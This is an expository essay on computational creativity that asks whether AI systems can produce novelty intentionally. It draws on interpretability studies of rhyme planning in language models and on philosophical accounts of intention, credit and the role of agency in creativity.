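# Computational creativity and whether AI systems can show intentional novelty

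## What computational creativity is and what intentional novelty means

Computational creativity is the research field that builds and studies computer programs whose behaviour observers would call creative. Such programs write poems and jokes, paint, compose music, invent board games and look for theorems. The field is mostly part of artificial intelligence, but it also draws a good deal on psychology and philosophy. One of its oldest questions is whether a program that makes something new can do so on purpose.

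In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku while it wrote rhyming couplets. In Anthropic's example for general readers, the first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line, about hunger, ends with "rabbit". The second line rhymes and makes sense, and quite possibly nobody had written it before. Whether that novelty was intentional depends on what intention requires. It might be enough that the model was aiming for a rhyme rather than producing one by chance. Progressively stricter definitions might require that it chose "rabbit" before starting the line, that the idea for the poem was its own, or that it knew it was writing a poem and wanted to. A system could well aim for a rhyme without meeting any of the stricter requirements.

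### The field and its definition

Colton and Wiggins (2012), in *Computational Creativity*, define the field as the philosophy, science and engineering of systems that take on "particular responsibilities" and so behave in ways that "unbiased observers would deem to be creative". These responsibilities distinguish such systems from tools like Photoshop, which leave every creative decision to the user. One example is The Painting Fool, a program that arranged rectangles into city skylines. At first it searched for arrangements that scored well on a formula written by a person. The researchers then handed the job of deciding what counts as a good skyline to a second program, HR, which invented ten scoring formulas of its own. One of these rewarded skylines with more buildings in the middle, and the search stacked buildings on top of one another, which no programmer had asked for.

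The definition leaves out the value of the work, because a program might invent its own measures of value. It also leaves out any likeness to human methods. It specifies unbiased observers because people tend to credit the programmer or the user regardless of what the program does. Researchers dismissively use the term "mere generation" for programs that only produce artefacts. Ventura, in *Mere Generation*, points out that nobody has adequately defined the phrase, and doubts that the question still matters to the field.

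Creativity has been a goal of AI since the field began. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth summer school, which people often treat as the start of AI, named creativity among its aims, as the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden recalls in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009). From the late 1960s the painter Harold Cohen developed AARON, a drawing and painting program whose pictures major galleries have shown. Organised research came later. The proceedings listed in the Association for Computational Creativity's *Bibliography* run from a 2004 workshop in Madrid to the sixteenth international conference, held in Brazil in 2025.

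### Originality, effectiveness and surprise

Psychologists mostly use what they call the standard definition of creativity, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger set out in 2012. *Creativity Reconsidered* (Pearson, Dennis and Cheong, 2026) gives its two conditions as originality (or novelty) and effectiveness (or usefulness, appropriateness, value). The second condition rules out a random string of letters, which is original but worthless. Kant had already remarked that there can be "original nonsense" (*Creativity*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2023). A couplet copied from an anthology may be excellent, but it fails the first condition because it is not original.

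Some philosophers object to the value condition because ingenious murders and frauds look creative but are not good. Berys Gaut replies that a creative thing need only be good of its kind, as a method of torture can be. Still and d'Inverno, in *A History of Creativity for Future AI Research*, object to the novelty condition. They trace the definition to the psychologist J. P. Guilford's 1950 lecture and to an advertising executive, Alex Osborn, and argue that it suits an economy that demands new products better than it suits traditional arts. Nearly everyone considers the Lindisfarne Gospels, illuminated around the early eighth century, creative, yet people admire them as the high point of a tradition. The objection seems right about manuscripts, but the definition is still usable wherever novelty is in dispute.

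In *The Creative Mind*, Boden added surprise to the criteria, defining creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. Her 2009 article lists only novelty and value. Her interest in surprise is an interest in how the idea came about, and it rests on two distinctions that the whole field has adopted.

An idea has psychological novelty if it is new to the person who had it, and historical novelty if nobody had it before. Newton's calculus was psychologically novel whether or not Leibniz developed it first. A student who works out unaided that free will might be compatible with determinism has had a creative idea, even though philosophers have defended that view for millennia. Boden focuses on explaining psychological novelty, because any historically novel idea is also new to the person who had it.

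The meaning of "new to its maker" is less obvious for a language model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a program's output as psychologically new if it differs from the program's past productions. By that test, a model that recites a stored couplet for the first time has produced something new. Comparing the output with what the model absorbed in training would be more natural, and by that comparison the couplet is not new. The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner separately requires originality, meaning that the maker did not copy the idea, and the recitation doesn't meet that requirement either.

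Boden also distinguishes three kinds of creativity by how the new idea arises. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways, as when Macbeth describes sleep as someone knitting up a torn sleeve. A program called JAPE used rules for joke forms and a network of over 30,000 linked word entries to make puns such as "What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer." Exploratory creativity produces something new within the rules of an accepted style, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Dickens explored English grammar, which sets no limit on the number of adjectives before a noun, when he used seven to describe Scrooge. Transformational creativity changes or drops a rule of the space, which makes previously impossible ideas possible. Chemists assumed that organic molecules were open strings of carbon atoms until Friedrich von Kekulé proposed that benzene is a closed ring.

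The rabbit couplet combines stock associations within a very old form, so it is combinational and exploratory but not transformational. Boden thought in 2009 that combination was the hardest of the three kinds for computers, because no program had the everyday knowledge that makes a combination apt. Language models have made that judgement outdated. The line between exploration and transformation is still blurred, as she said, because even a trivial rule change permits something that was not permitted before.

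Her most telling example of transformation by a machine was an accident. A team at the University of Sussex used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies candidates and keeps the best, to develop electronic oscillator circuits. One result was a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. It depended on factors including the order in which the switches had been set and a soldering iron left plugged in on a workbench. The receiver was a surprising new kind of sensor, but the team had not been trying to make one, and the algorithm was selecting for oscillation.

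### Judging the product or the process

Whether that accident matters depends on whether one judges creativity by the output alone (the product view) or also by how the output came about (the process view). Jordanous (2016), in *Four PPPPerspectives on computational creativity in theory and in practice*, observes that the field has traditionally considered only these two views, and urges it to consider the producer and the surrounding environment as well.

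Product tests are convenient because researchers can show people unlabelled human and machine poems and see whether they can tell them apart or which they prefer. Colton and Wiggins object that such blind tests reward pastiche and that the art world does not work this way, since dealers sell an artist's history, ideas and methods along with the canvas. People seem to consider process in everyday judgements too. Someone who admires a pattern of stones on a beach as creative will probably still admire it, but stop calling it creative, after learning that wind and waves made it.

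Under a product view, a reader can judge the rabbit couplet creative from the text alone. Intention, however, is a fact about the process that produced it. The reader may infer an intention from the poem, but a process with an aim and one without could produce identical couplets.

### Lovelace's objection

The classic argument against machine creativity is also about process. In October 1842, the engineer Luigi Menabrea published an account in French of Charles Babbage's lectures on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Babbage never completed. Ada Lovelace translated it into English and added long notes, which appeared in 1843, though they are often dated to 1842. Lovelace wrote in *Notes by the Translator* that the engine has "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her account, it does only what people know how to order it to do, and so helps them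 use knowledge they already have.

Lovelace allowed that the Analytical Engine could produce new and elaborate things. In an earlier note she supposed that it might compose "elaborate and scientific pieces of music" if someone could express the relations of musical sounds in a suitable form. In her view, the credit for that music would go to whoever had worked out the orders the engine followed.

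Boden replies that a computer can do only what its program enables it to do, but that this is much more than what the programmer explicitly tells it to do. Programs have bugs, for example, and AARON produces colour schemes that Cohen admitted he would not have had the courage to use. This is a sound answer to the claim that machines cannot surprise their makers, but a weaker one to the question of whether machines deserve credit for what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, found moves outside human convention, but concludes that praise and blame go to its engineers.

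Lovelace could treat specifying a machine's output and setting its purpose as the same thing, but machine learning has separated them. Nobody at Anthropic had a rule that would produce the line about the rabbit, but people did decide that the model should answer requests, and a person requested the poem. If Lovelace's objection still holds, it holds as a claim about whose aims the machine serves.

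### How generative models produce something new

A generative model is a program trained on many examples that produces new text, images or sound resembling them. Its core is a neural network, a very large formula with adjustable numbers, often billions of them. Training means repeatedly running examples through the formula, measuring the error, and adjusting the numbers slightly to reduce it. Sampling means using the trained formula to produce an output, nearly always with some randomness.

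A generative adversarial network consists of two networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an output such as an image, and the discriminator estimates the probability that an image came from the training collection. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell real images from generated ones, and adjusts the generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies as real. Once the generator can do this, the discriminator is no longer needed, and each new list of random numbers gives a new image. Because the generator is trained to produce images that resemble the examples, nothing in the basic method rewards departing from them.

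Diffusion models, which underlie most well-known image generators, learn to remove noise from pictures. In training, the computer adds varying amounts of random noise to a picture, and the network learns to predict the noise so that the computer can subtract it. To make a new picture, the computer starts from pure noise and removes a bit of the predicted noise at a time until an image remains. Because the network trained on pictures together with their captions, the words of the prompt, which is the user's written request, shift each prediction toward a picture that matches them. The same request for a rabbit produces a different rabbit if the starting noise is different.

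Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure raises the probability of the token that came next. Developers then train the model further on example answers and reward outputs that human raters approve of or that pass automatic checks. To write, the program starts with the prompt, draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. Many recent models also write out their working at length before the answer, where they can replace a draft line with a better one.

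The temperature setting controls how adventurous each draw is. The network gives every candidate token *i* a score *z*ᵢ, and the program turns the scores into probabilities by the rule

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

where *T* is the temperature. Suppose that at the end of the second line only three words are in the running, "rabbit" with a score of 2, "habit" with 1 and "carrot" with 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 "rabbit" climbs to 87 per cent and "carrot" falls below 2. At 2 the three stand at 51, 31 and 19 per cent, and roughly one couplet in five fails to rhyme. As the temperature approaches zero, the program takes the top-scoring word every time.

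So a user can get more novelty by changing a sampling setting, but this novelty comes from chance. The scores stay the same, and nothing in the network has become directed at the unusual. If the user's prompt includes a request for an unexpected rhyme, however, the request changes the scores themselves, and the model's behaviour shifts towards the unusual at the user's instruction.

### Four senses of intention

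"Intentional novelty" is shorthand for novelty that a system aims at, as opposed to novelty that comes from chance or from following instructions. It is not a standard term. Researchers write about intentional agency, intentionality, and creative autonomy, which is roughly a system's capacity to set and revise its own standards. They use these terms differently. Pearson and colleagues take intentional agency to mean acting on goals that one consciously represents and desires, yet in the same paper they use "agent" for any goal-directed system. Four senses cover most of this usage, though the grouping is a convenience and not an established taxonomy.

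Goal direction is the weakest sense of intention. It means that behaviour is organised towards a result and adjusts when something blocks the way. An experiment in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) comes close to testing for it. The researchers altered the internal activity of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models so that the second line of a couplet headed towards a different rhyme. They then gave the altered beginning of the line to the same model without the interference. The model still ended the line with the original rhyme in nearly 60 per cent of cases. This figure somewhat overstates the models' ability, because the test used only couplets that they had already rhymed successfully.

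A model could do all that without representing the last word until it got there. Advance planning also requires a representation of the output that forms beforehand and shapes it. Lindsey and colleagues found signs of "rabbit" inside Claude 3.5 Haiku before the second line began, although they found such signs in only about half of the poems they examined. In *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026), by contrast, small open models seemed to pick the rhyme as they wrote it. Over 8,640 composed lines, interventions at the line break never changed the rhyme, while the same interventions at the final word did. The probes may have missed a plan stored in some other form. *What's the plan?* (2026), which covers 23 models, including small ones, does report implicit planning, so the two results are in tension. If the small models do pick the rhyme as they write it, they have goal direction without advance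 planning.

Even if "rabbit" was in place from the start, the goal of writing a couplet came from the user, and the disposition to grant such requests came from training. Goal ownership means that the goals arise from the system's own concerns and not only from its designer or user. The philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers don't "give a damn", which would mean they have no such concerns. Ownership can't depend only on who proposed the goal, since a poet who writes to commission also takes the subject from a patron. But that poet has reasons for accepting, could have refused, and cares how the poem turns out. Much of the dispute is about how much of this a machine would need, and whether concerns that a designer built in could ever count as the machine's own.

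In the strongest sense of intention, the system is conscious of its goal and wants it. A program could keep a record of its couplets, tire of endings it can predict, and look for others without being asked. If "tire" means only that some internal number falls, the program arguably has a goal of its own but no awareness of it. Philosophers who hold the intentional agency condition, which says that only conscious, purposeful action can produce something creative, would deny that its couplets are creative. The rhyme experiments cannot settle whether a system has conscious intentions, because they detect representations and not experiences.

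However, the stronger senses do not always include the weaker ones. A jazz soloist may consciously want to play something new, for reasons nobody else supplied, without having particular notes in mind.

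## Whether anyone can intend to make something new

A soloist who wants to play something new cannot intend a particular phrase in advance, because a phrase she already had in mind would not be new to her. Philosophers of art noticed this difficulty in human creativity long before language models existed. It matters for machines because it is unfair to expect intentional novelty from a program if the idea makes no sense even for a musician.

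### The puzzle in steps

*The Programming Theory of Creativity* (Allen, 2025) starts from two requirements that most philosophers of creativity accept. First, the maker must in some sense have intended the work. A painter who trips and spills paint over a canvas has not made a creative painting, however good it looks. Second, at least one feature of the work must be psychologically novel. Someone who completes a paint-by-numbers picture exactly as directed intends the whole result but only copies a design.

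Together, the requirements seem to rule out creativity altogether:

1. A creative work has a feature that is new to its maker.
2. The maker intended that feature.
3. To intend a feature, the maker must already have it in mind.
4. A feature that the maker already had in mind is not new to the maker.

The last three statements contradict the first, so at least one of the four must be false. The fourth looks easy to deny, but denying it moves the puzzle to an earlier point. In one of Allen's examples, a graphic designer working for an environmentally friendly company comes up with a letter "o" shaped like a leaf. Suppose she thought of it on Monday and drew it on Tuesday. The drawing was no surprise to her, but the idea was new on Monday, and that is surely enough novelty. Yet she could not have intended on Monday to think of a leaf-shaped "o", because forming that intention would already have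 involved thinking of one.

Denying the second statement is more promising. The maker must have intended the work, but need not have intended each of its features. People often intend something general before they settle the particulars. Someone can set out to buy a present that will surprise a friend without knowing what the present will be. Similarly, the designer can intend to make a new letter that suits the company without intending the leaf.

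That mostly answers what Allen calls the logical problem, which is how creativity is possible if it requires both intention and novelty. It does much less to answer the credit problem, which is why the maker deserves credit for a feature she did not specifically intend. A person who buys a lottery ticket intends to win, but if she does, nobody admires her for it. An account of creative intention has to explain how the designer differs from the lottery winner.

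### Earlier answers

Allen finds versions of the puzzle in the work of three philosophers of art, Monroe Beardsley (in 1965), Paisley Livingston and Nick Zangwill. *Creativity, Spontaneity, and Merit* (Kauppinen, 2021) cites an older version by Vincent Tomas from 1958. Tomas thought artists cannot say precisely where they are going but can tell when a direction is wrong, so they stay in control by criticising what they have done. Berys Gaut objected that this does not explain how artists could recognise a wrong direction without some conception of the goal.

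Beardsley held that a work's aesthetic value would be the same if a volcano had produced it. This product view would remove the credit problem. Stokes replies in *A Metaphysics of Creativity* that people attribute creativity primarily to a process that ends in an accomplishment.

Zangwill kept a role for the maker and divided making into two steps. The artist first has an insight that something made in a certain way would have certain aesthetic qualities, and then intends to make it that way. Novelty and intention don't conflict because the novelty comes with the insight, before the intention, but the artist did not intend to have the insight. Zangwill also required artists to be right, to some extent, about which physical features produce which aesthetic qualities. Zangwill (2009) later wrote that he "would not kill for" this condition, and that aesthetic intent might be enough.

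Livingston (2005) holds in *Art and intention* that intentions need not be conscious or successful. Unconscious intentions could explain how artists surprise themselves, but only if part of the artist's mind already had the idea, and the puzzle would then apply to that part.

Philosophers still disagree about whether artists intentionally control what they create. *Aesthetic Reactive Attitudes and Artistic Responsibility* (Kubala, 2025) lists Livingston, Zangwill and Antonia Peacocke among those who think so and Kauppinen among those who do not. Kubala adds that artists rarely, if ever, work out a conception fully before they start, and that it becomes more definite as they carry it out.

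### Peacocke's proto-work

Peacocke, a philosopher at Stanford University, offers an answer in a chapter of King's *Art and philosophy* (2025). On her refinement model, as Allen describes it, the artist encounters a "proto-work" early in the process, a representation of the future work that she can at first pick out in thought only as "this" or "that". A composer might have a sense of a piece before she can hum a bar of it. Her intentions then refer to the proto-work. She may want to do justice to *that*, or feel that *this* needs a slower ending. As she works, she refines the match between the proto-work and the actual piece.

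The composer can make something new because she never intends the piece in full detail. If she could, she would have no need to create it. She deserves credit because her choices respond to something she is trying to realise. On this model, one could also reply to Gaut that the composer can reject a passage for not fitting the proto-work even if she can't describe the proto-work. But if the proto-work is definite enough to rule passages out, it must already contain some of the novelty, and she didn't intend that particular proto-work to come to her.

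Allen objects that many creative people have nothing like a proto-work. The painter Duaiv reports that he sometimes doesn't know where a picture is going and surprises himself. Francis Bacon called himself "a medium for accident and chance". Surrealists practised automatic drawing, in which the artist lets the pencil wander. Allen also imagines a naturalist who catalogues the beetles in her backyard out of curiosity, finds one with unexpected markings, and begins to investigate whether it is a new species.

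These cases are not equally strong. A painter who starts with no idea may acquire a proto-work after a few strokes, and artists do not always describe their own methods accurately. The naturalist clearly had no target, but the beetle already existed, and many people would call finding it luck or good observation. Improvised performance is probably the hardest case for Peacocke, because the performer commits to each note as she plays it and cannot go back to refine it.

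### Allen's two levels of intention

Allen's own theory distinguishes broad planning intentions from specific implementation intentions, though the difference is one of degree. A planning intention sets a direction without fixing the steps or specifying exactly what would count as success. It can be as loose as wanting to see what happens when one paints with one's eyes closed. An implementation intention might be to put an orange stroke here.

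A planning intention "programs for" implementation intentions, a phrase Allen adapts from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. In 1990 they tried to explain how a mental state can be relevant to a movement when brain states already seem to do all the causing. Their answer was that wanting to lift a finger makes it suitably probable that some brain state will occur that lifts it. Allen's version is weaker. A plan to build a thirty-foot wooden sculpture makes it likely that the sculptor will form intentions to saw and glue, and much less likely that she will form intentions to bend metal or sing, but it doesn't force any of them. If *G* is the planning intention and *S* is a set of specific intentions that it programs for, the idea is roughly that

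P(*S* | *G*) > P(*S* | not *G*), while P(*S* | *G*) < 1

and that the first difference is a significant one.

Something new arises when a maker acts on a specific intention and the work gains a feature she had not foreseen. Allen imagines a novelist who plans a book about climate change and the colonisation of space. While developing the plot, he reads opinion pieces about depopulation and suddenly sees that the voyage in his story could be a secret scheme to get rid of people, with no real destination. He deserves credit for the twist because it came from steps his plan made likely. The painter who tripped deserves no credit for the spill, because no intention of hers led to it in this way.

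### A chemist looking for a faster battery

Suppose a chemist wants to make a lithium-ion battery that charges faster than existing ones, which is one of Allen's examples of a planning intention. She tries various coatings on an electrode and dries one batch at a higher temperature than usual. The coating cracks. She had always thought of cracks as a defect, but the battery charges faster because lithium can move through the gaps.

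According to Allen, Peacocke suggests that someone with a definite puzzle can intend a solution that meets constraints set in advance. The chemist's constraints might be charging time, capacity and safety. These rule out most coatings without describing the one that works, so the cracked coating can be new to her and still be what she was looking for. If she had also vaguely sensed that the answer would be "something like a sponge", she would have had something closer to a proto-work, and the cracks might have seemed to her to match it.

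On Allen's theory, her plan made her likely to form intentions to coat electrodes, vary the temperature and measure the results. One of those intentions led to the cracks, so she deserves credit for them.

The two accounts lead to different conclusions if the cracked coating does not improve charging but turns out to absorb moisture extremely well. This result meets none of the chemist's constraints, so under the refinement model she earns no credit unless she notices the property and forms a new aim. Allen could credit her immediately, because in his theory a planning intention need not succeed. His example is an architect who has a new idea for the look of a bridge and leaves the job before solving the engineering problem. But the architect recognised his idea as an idea. The refinement model seems closer to the truth, because until the chemist sees what her coating might be good for, she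 has only a failed battery with an odd property.

### How strong the link has to be

Allen never says how probable the specific intentions must be, and uses two standards that can give different answers. The first requires the plan to make those intentions "suitably probable", and the second requires it to make them significantly more probable than they would otherwise have been. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that the chemist will decide to dry a batch at that temperature while working on the battery, and a 1 in 50,000 chance if she were working on something else. Her plan makes the decision a thousand times more likely, but it is still unlikely. The standard should be the increase in probability. Requiring a high probability would deny credit to the chemist, and probably to the most original people generally, because other people with the same plan have usually already tried the likely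 steps.

An intention can easily raise the probability of an accident, though. Someone who plans to paint is far more likely to trip over a drop cloth and spill paint than someone who doesn't. Allen can still exclude the spill because tripping is not an intention, but that reason doesn't depend on the probabilities. The distinction is also a fine one, since the chemist gets credit for the cracks if she turned the dial deliberately but not if her sleeve caught it, even though in both cases she didn't foresee the cracks and did recognise their value.

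Exhaustive search is also a problem. Gaut gives the example of Charles Goodyear, who is said to have come up with vulcanised rubber by trying every available option. Gaut regards this as uncreative. Yet Goodyear specifically intended each trial, and his plan made each one likely, so the search easily satisfies Allen's theory of intention. Allen allows that creativity may require more than intention and novelty, but doesn't say what. This gap is serious when the theory is applied to computers, which are very good at exhaustive search.

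Sometimes an idea seems to come without any plan. Kekulé reportedly thought of the benzene ring while staring into a fire and imagining a snake eating its tail. Allen's better reply is that Kekulé had already been working on the structure and his mind kept working on it in the background, which psychologists call incubation. This is plausible for Kekulé, but Allen also cites a survey of European patent holders in which half of the patents came from something like serendipity, often during work on an unrelated project. If an idea that arrives during other work still counts as intended because of an old plan, it is hard to think of an idea that would not count.

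Kauppinen suggests a better measure, which is whether the maker would have come up with something apt in many nearby possible worlds, meaning situations that differ only slightly from the actual one. Andrew Marvell could easily have missed the word "vegetable" when he wrote of "my vegetable love", but he would often have found another good word. The measure is the chance of getting some good result, not the particular one that occurred. If sixty different coatings would work and the chemist has a 1 per cent chance of ending up with each, she has a 60 per cent chance of success, even though each coating is unlikely. The lottery winner, by contrast, would have lost in nearly every nearby world.

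An exhaustive search would also succeed in most nearby worlds, so it matters how the candidates arise. Kauppinen imagines that Anna proposes words at random, without knowing what they are for, and Belle accepts or rejects them. Kauppinen judges that neither Anna nor Belle is creative, and nor is the pair. A real poet has what Kauppinen calls an aspirational aim, such as writing an insightful poem. This aim is too evaluative to serve as a blueprint, but it affects which possibilities the poet notices. The judgement about Anna and Belle is convincing for two people who know nothing of each other's purposes, but less so for a single painter who makes random marks and builds on the good ones.

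Kauppinen thinks Marvell deserves credit for his words because the way things strike him is part of who he is, even though he didn't control which words came to him. Kubala thinks that when people admire artists, they credit them for their aesthetic judgement. People expect artists to be sensitive to what would make the work better or worse, but not to be able to give reasons for each choice.

### What each account would require of a machine

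To satisfy the refinement model, a machine would need to keep an incomplete representation of the coming work while the work takes shape, and revise its drafts to fit that representation. Choosing a rhyme word before starting the line might be part of this, but a word that is already settled is more like a blueprint than a proto-work. Better evidence would be a series of revisions that all move towards something the prompt does not specify and the first draft does not achieve.

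Allen's theory would require two levels of intention. Researchers could test the probabilistic part by changing a system's aim and counting how often it takes each kind of step. Nearly any program that follows instructions would pass, so the main question is whether its internal states are intentions. Conscious intention would be a much more demanding requirement than goal direction. Allen doesn't choose between them, and says only in a footnote that "we might deny" that intention or curiosity guides language models that discover proteins.

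The accounts also differ on why the Sussex team's accidental radio receiver might not qualify. On the refinement model, it falls short because nothing in the process was aiming at a receiver. On Allen's theory, missing the target would not matter, and the evolutionary algorithm would fall short only if it had no intentions at all. Kauppinen's test looks at how the candidates are produced. A program that generates candidates at random and then filters them works like Anna and Belle. To be more like Marvell, it would need an aim that influences which candidates it generates.

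When a person asks a language model for a poem, the broad plan comes from the person and the specific steps from the model. In Allen's examples, both come from the same person, so the theory doesn't settle who deserves the credit when they are divided. Kubala points out that people praise architects and film directors for their vision even though others do much of the practical work. By that standard, a user with a detailed vision of the poem would have a good claim to the credit, while one who types only "write something original" would have a much weaker claim. Allen doubts that wanting to "make something creative" is much of an intention even in a person, because it hardly makes any particular steps more likely until the person turns it into a more definite aim. If the model, rather than the user, turns the request into a definite aim, then the model has done most of the planning.

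## Whether creativity requires intention

Many philosophers would deny that a poem was creative even if a language model did most of the planning for it. They accept the intentional agency condition and doubt that a language model does anything consciously or on purpose. The puzzle about intending something new rests on the assumption that a creative maker must have intended the work. That assumption needs its own argument, because the standard definition of creativity requires only originality and effectiveness.

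### The case for the condition

The usual argument that creativity requires intention is a counterexample to the standard definition of creativity. Berys Gaut imagines a visitor to a studio who knocks over a set of paints, which happen to form a beautiful and original picture on a canvas. Gaut thinks the visitor was merely lucky. Currie and Turner (2023), in *Creativity Without Agency*, quote a passage in which he lists similar cases from nature, including an oyster that produces a new pearl, a tree that grows an elegant canopy of leaves, and tectonic movements that produce unique diamonds. For Gaut, none of these is creative because none is an agent.

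Gaut excludes more than accidents from creativity. According to *AI Creativity*, a summary for general readers by the philosopher Alice Helliwell, he also excludes mechanical search through the options, rule-following such as painting by numbers, and making things without evaluating them. A small child who never knows when to stop painting may produce a lovely picture if an adult takes the paper away at the right moment, but Gaut would not call the child creative. The maker in these cases lacks what Gaut calls flair. A maker with flair has a purpose, understands the domain, judges whether a rule is worth following, and can tell when to continue, change course or stop.

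Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity* (2018), defend a requirement of agency by looking at how people use the word "creative". Someone who said "This sunset is creative" would seem to be talking nonsense, although a sunset can be new and beautiful. So would someone who said that *Guernica* is creative but that no one is responsible for it. Paul and Stokes explain both reactions by treating "creative" as a term of praise. Their argument is roughly this:

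1. To call something creative is to praise its maker.
2. Praise is appropriate only if the maker is responsible for the result.
3. Only a maker that acts intentionally is responsible in this way.
4. So only the result of intentional action can be creative.

They also consider how people defend their judgements about creativity. If Maggie calls Jackson Pollock's *White Light* creative and Phil asks why, she will probably describe how Pollock laid the canvas on the floor, dripped and threw paint at it, and wanted the painting to express his gestures. Finally, they imagine a world whose inhabitants produce the equivalents of artworks and tools by instinct, as easily as people breathe. They think this world would contain no creativity.

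Paul and Stokes admit that none of these arguments is conclusive alone. Maggie's answer suggests that people care about how a thing came to exist, but not that the process must be intentional. A palaeontologist explaining why a dinosaur's skull is remarkable would also describe how it evolved. The instinctive makers are hard to judge without knowing how they respond to an unfamiliar problem. If instinct supplied them with a new and suitable tool every time, quite a few people would probably call them creative. The case for requiring intention therefore rests mainly on the argument from praise.

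None of these arguments shows that creativity requires consciousness. The minimal version of the requirement that Paul and Stokes discuss is that a creative thing must be "the non-accidental result of agency". Pearson and colleagues define the intentional agency condition more strictly, requiring the maker's goals to be conscious. The spilled paint example doesn't distinguish between these versions, because the clumsy visitor had no aim for the picture, conscious or unconscious. A better test would be something that systematically produces new and valuable things without being aware of doing so.

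### Evolution and artists who try not to think

Currie and Turner think evolution is a case of this kind. Their main example is the ceratopsids, horned dinosaurs that include *Triceratops*. Ceratopsid skulls vary dramatically on a template of a nose horn, a bony frill, and sometimes two brow horns. Currie and Turner find all three of Boden's kinds of creativity in evolution. It combines familiar things when a horse and a donkey produce a mule. It explores when selection favours the variants that suit an environment. It transforms what is possible when single cells give rise to bodies with many specialised cells, which can be far larger than any single cell.

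Evolution also differs from the spilled paint because, although mutations may be random, selection is sensitive to how well each variant does. Currie and Turner therefore propose a version of flair that doesn't require an agent. A process has it if the process works in the ways Boden described, responds to its context, is spontaneous (meaning hard to predict), and leads people to ask how the result came about. Humans achieve this by having goals and understanding what they are doing, but Currie and Turner see goals and understanding as only one way of being creative, rather than what makes a process creative.

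They agree that nobody should praise evolution, since it has "nowhere to pin medals of praise", but they deny that creativity always calls for praise. This seems right up to a point. "Beautiful" is a compliment too, and Paul and Stokes apply it to sunsets, so a compliment does not always presuppose that somebody is responsible. Paul and Stokes could answer that "creative" gives credit as well as a compliment, and the sentence about *Guernica* suggests that it does when people talk about a painter's work. But that sentence may sound wrong only because everyone knows that Picasso painted *Guernica*.

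Currie and Turner's other argument is much less convincing. They suggest that a process is creative if its products reward aesthetic attention and learning about the process deepens that attention. In a variant of Gaut's paint example, someone thrashes about in a dark room full of paint and produces a brilliant abstract picture. Currie and Turner accept that this process was creative and deny only that the person deserves praise for it. They didn't need to accept this, because their own version of flair would have excluded the thrashing, since nothing in it was sensitive to how the picture was turning out. They acknowledge that their two arguments might be in tension. They also acknowledge that there might be two concepts of creativity, only one of which requires intention, and that their reasons for preferring a single concept are weak.

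Some human artists also seem to work without a clear conscious aim. Langland-Hassan, in *Creativity, Imagination, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes Paul Simon, who says he consciously tries not to think about what a song should say, because otherwise he will only write what he saw on television or read in the paper. Neil Young says he quits as soon as he starts thinking and resumes when an idea comes "out of nowhere". Langland-Hassan concludes that songs that arise this way are presumably not intentional.

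That conclusion is too strong. Simon and Young sat down to write songs, and Simon had a deliberate method for writing better ones. In Allen's terms, they had a planning intention, even if they did not intend particular lines. Their reports are more of a problem for the claim that the intention must be conscious. The decision to sit down with a guitar is conscious, but bad songwriters make it too. Whatever makes Young's songs better than theirs seems to happen mostly outside his awareness, so anyone who defends the claim has to explain why the conscious part is the one that matters.

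On Kauppinen's account, Marvell gets credit for words he did not choose to think of, so praise may not require conscious control. This helps Simon and Young more than it helps a language model, because there must still be a self to praise.

### Reasons to deny that models are creative

Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency* (2021), show the reader images by an "up-and-coming visual artist" who takes requests, including a still life in "ethereal blue". They then reveal that the artist is a program. They expect the reader to still find the images lovely or serene, but to hesitate to call the program creative. People who defend this hesitation disagree about what the program lacks.

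The psychologist Mark Runco, who helped write the standard definition, said in 2023 that AI produces only "pseudo-creativity". His later article, *Theoretical Overlap and Pragmatic Discrepancies Among Philosophy, Psychology, and Engineering*, calls it the "ostensible creativity of AI". His reason is that the human creative process is different. Holyoak (2026) describes that process as highly autonomous, because people are motivated from within, choose their own goals and methods, and evaluate what they make. It is also authentic, because they express something of their own consciousness. Holyoak has argued elsewhere that human creativity depends on emotion and subjective experience, and that no non-biological computer could have these.

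Pearson and colleagues object that this is too prescriptive. Experts and ordinary speakers call trees, evolution and AI systems creative, and some of the experts do so after explicitly granting that these things have no conscious intentions. Pearson and colleagues would prefer a theory that explains this usage over one that dismisses it as a mistake. Runco could fairly reply that usage is a poor guide to what things are, since people used to call whales fish. But zoologists had good reasons for reclassifying whales, and Runco needs a comparable reason for thinking that the difference between human and other processes is important. If "pseudo-creative" means only "not creating things the way humans do", almost everyone can agree that models are pseudo-creative without agreeing on whether they are creative.

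Another explanation is that people call models creative because they project intentions onto them. Pearson and colleagues reply that most people in the United States do not believe AI is conscious, and that Langland-Hassan and others call AI creative while denying that it has intentional agency. But they overstate the position of Langland-Hassan, who leaves open whether AI systems are agents and says there may be no clear reason to deny it.

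According to Pearson and colleagues, Lindsay Brainard thinks creativity requires curiosity. This would explain why filling a canvas with random marks seems different from trying things out to see what happens. But probably not all creative people are curious about what they are making. A copywriter bored with toothpaste may still think of a brilliant slogan for it. Brainard could reply that the copywriter was at least curious about whether a phrase would work. But if so little curiosity is enough, a program that tries out phrases because it cannot predict how well they will score might have it too. A definition of curiosity that included caring about the answer would exclude the program, but probably the copywriter as well.

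Perhaps the intentions behind a model's output belong to people. Programmers wrote the training procedure, other people chose the data, and a user wrote the prompt, so on this view a poem the model produces is not accidental, and these people deserve the credit. Pearson and colleagues object that none of them can accurately envision what the model will produce. Many prompts are short, and some image generators use a language model to rewrite them before generating an image.

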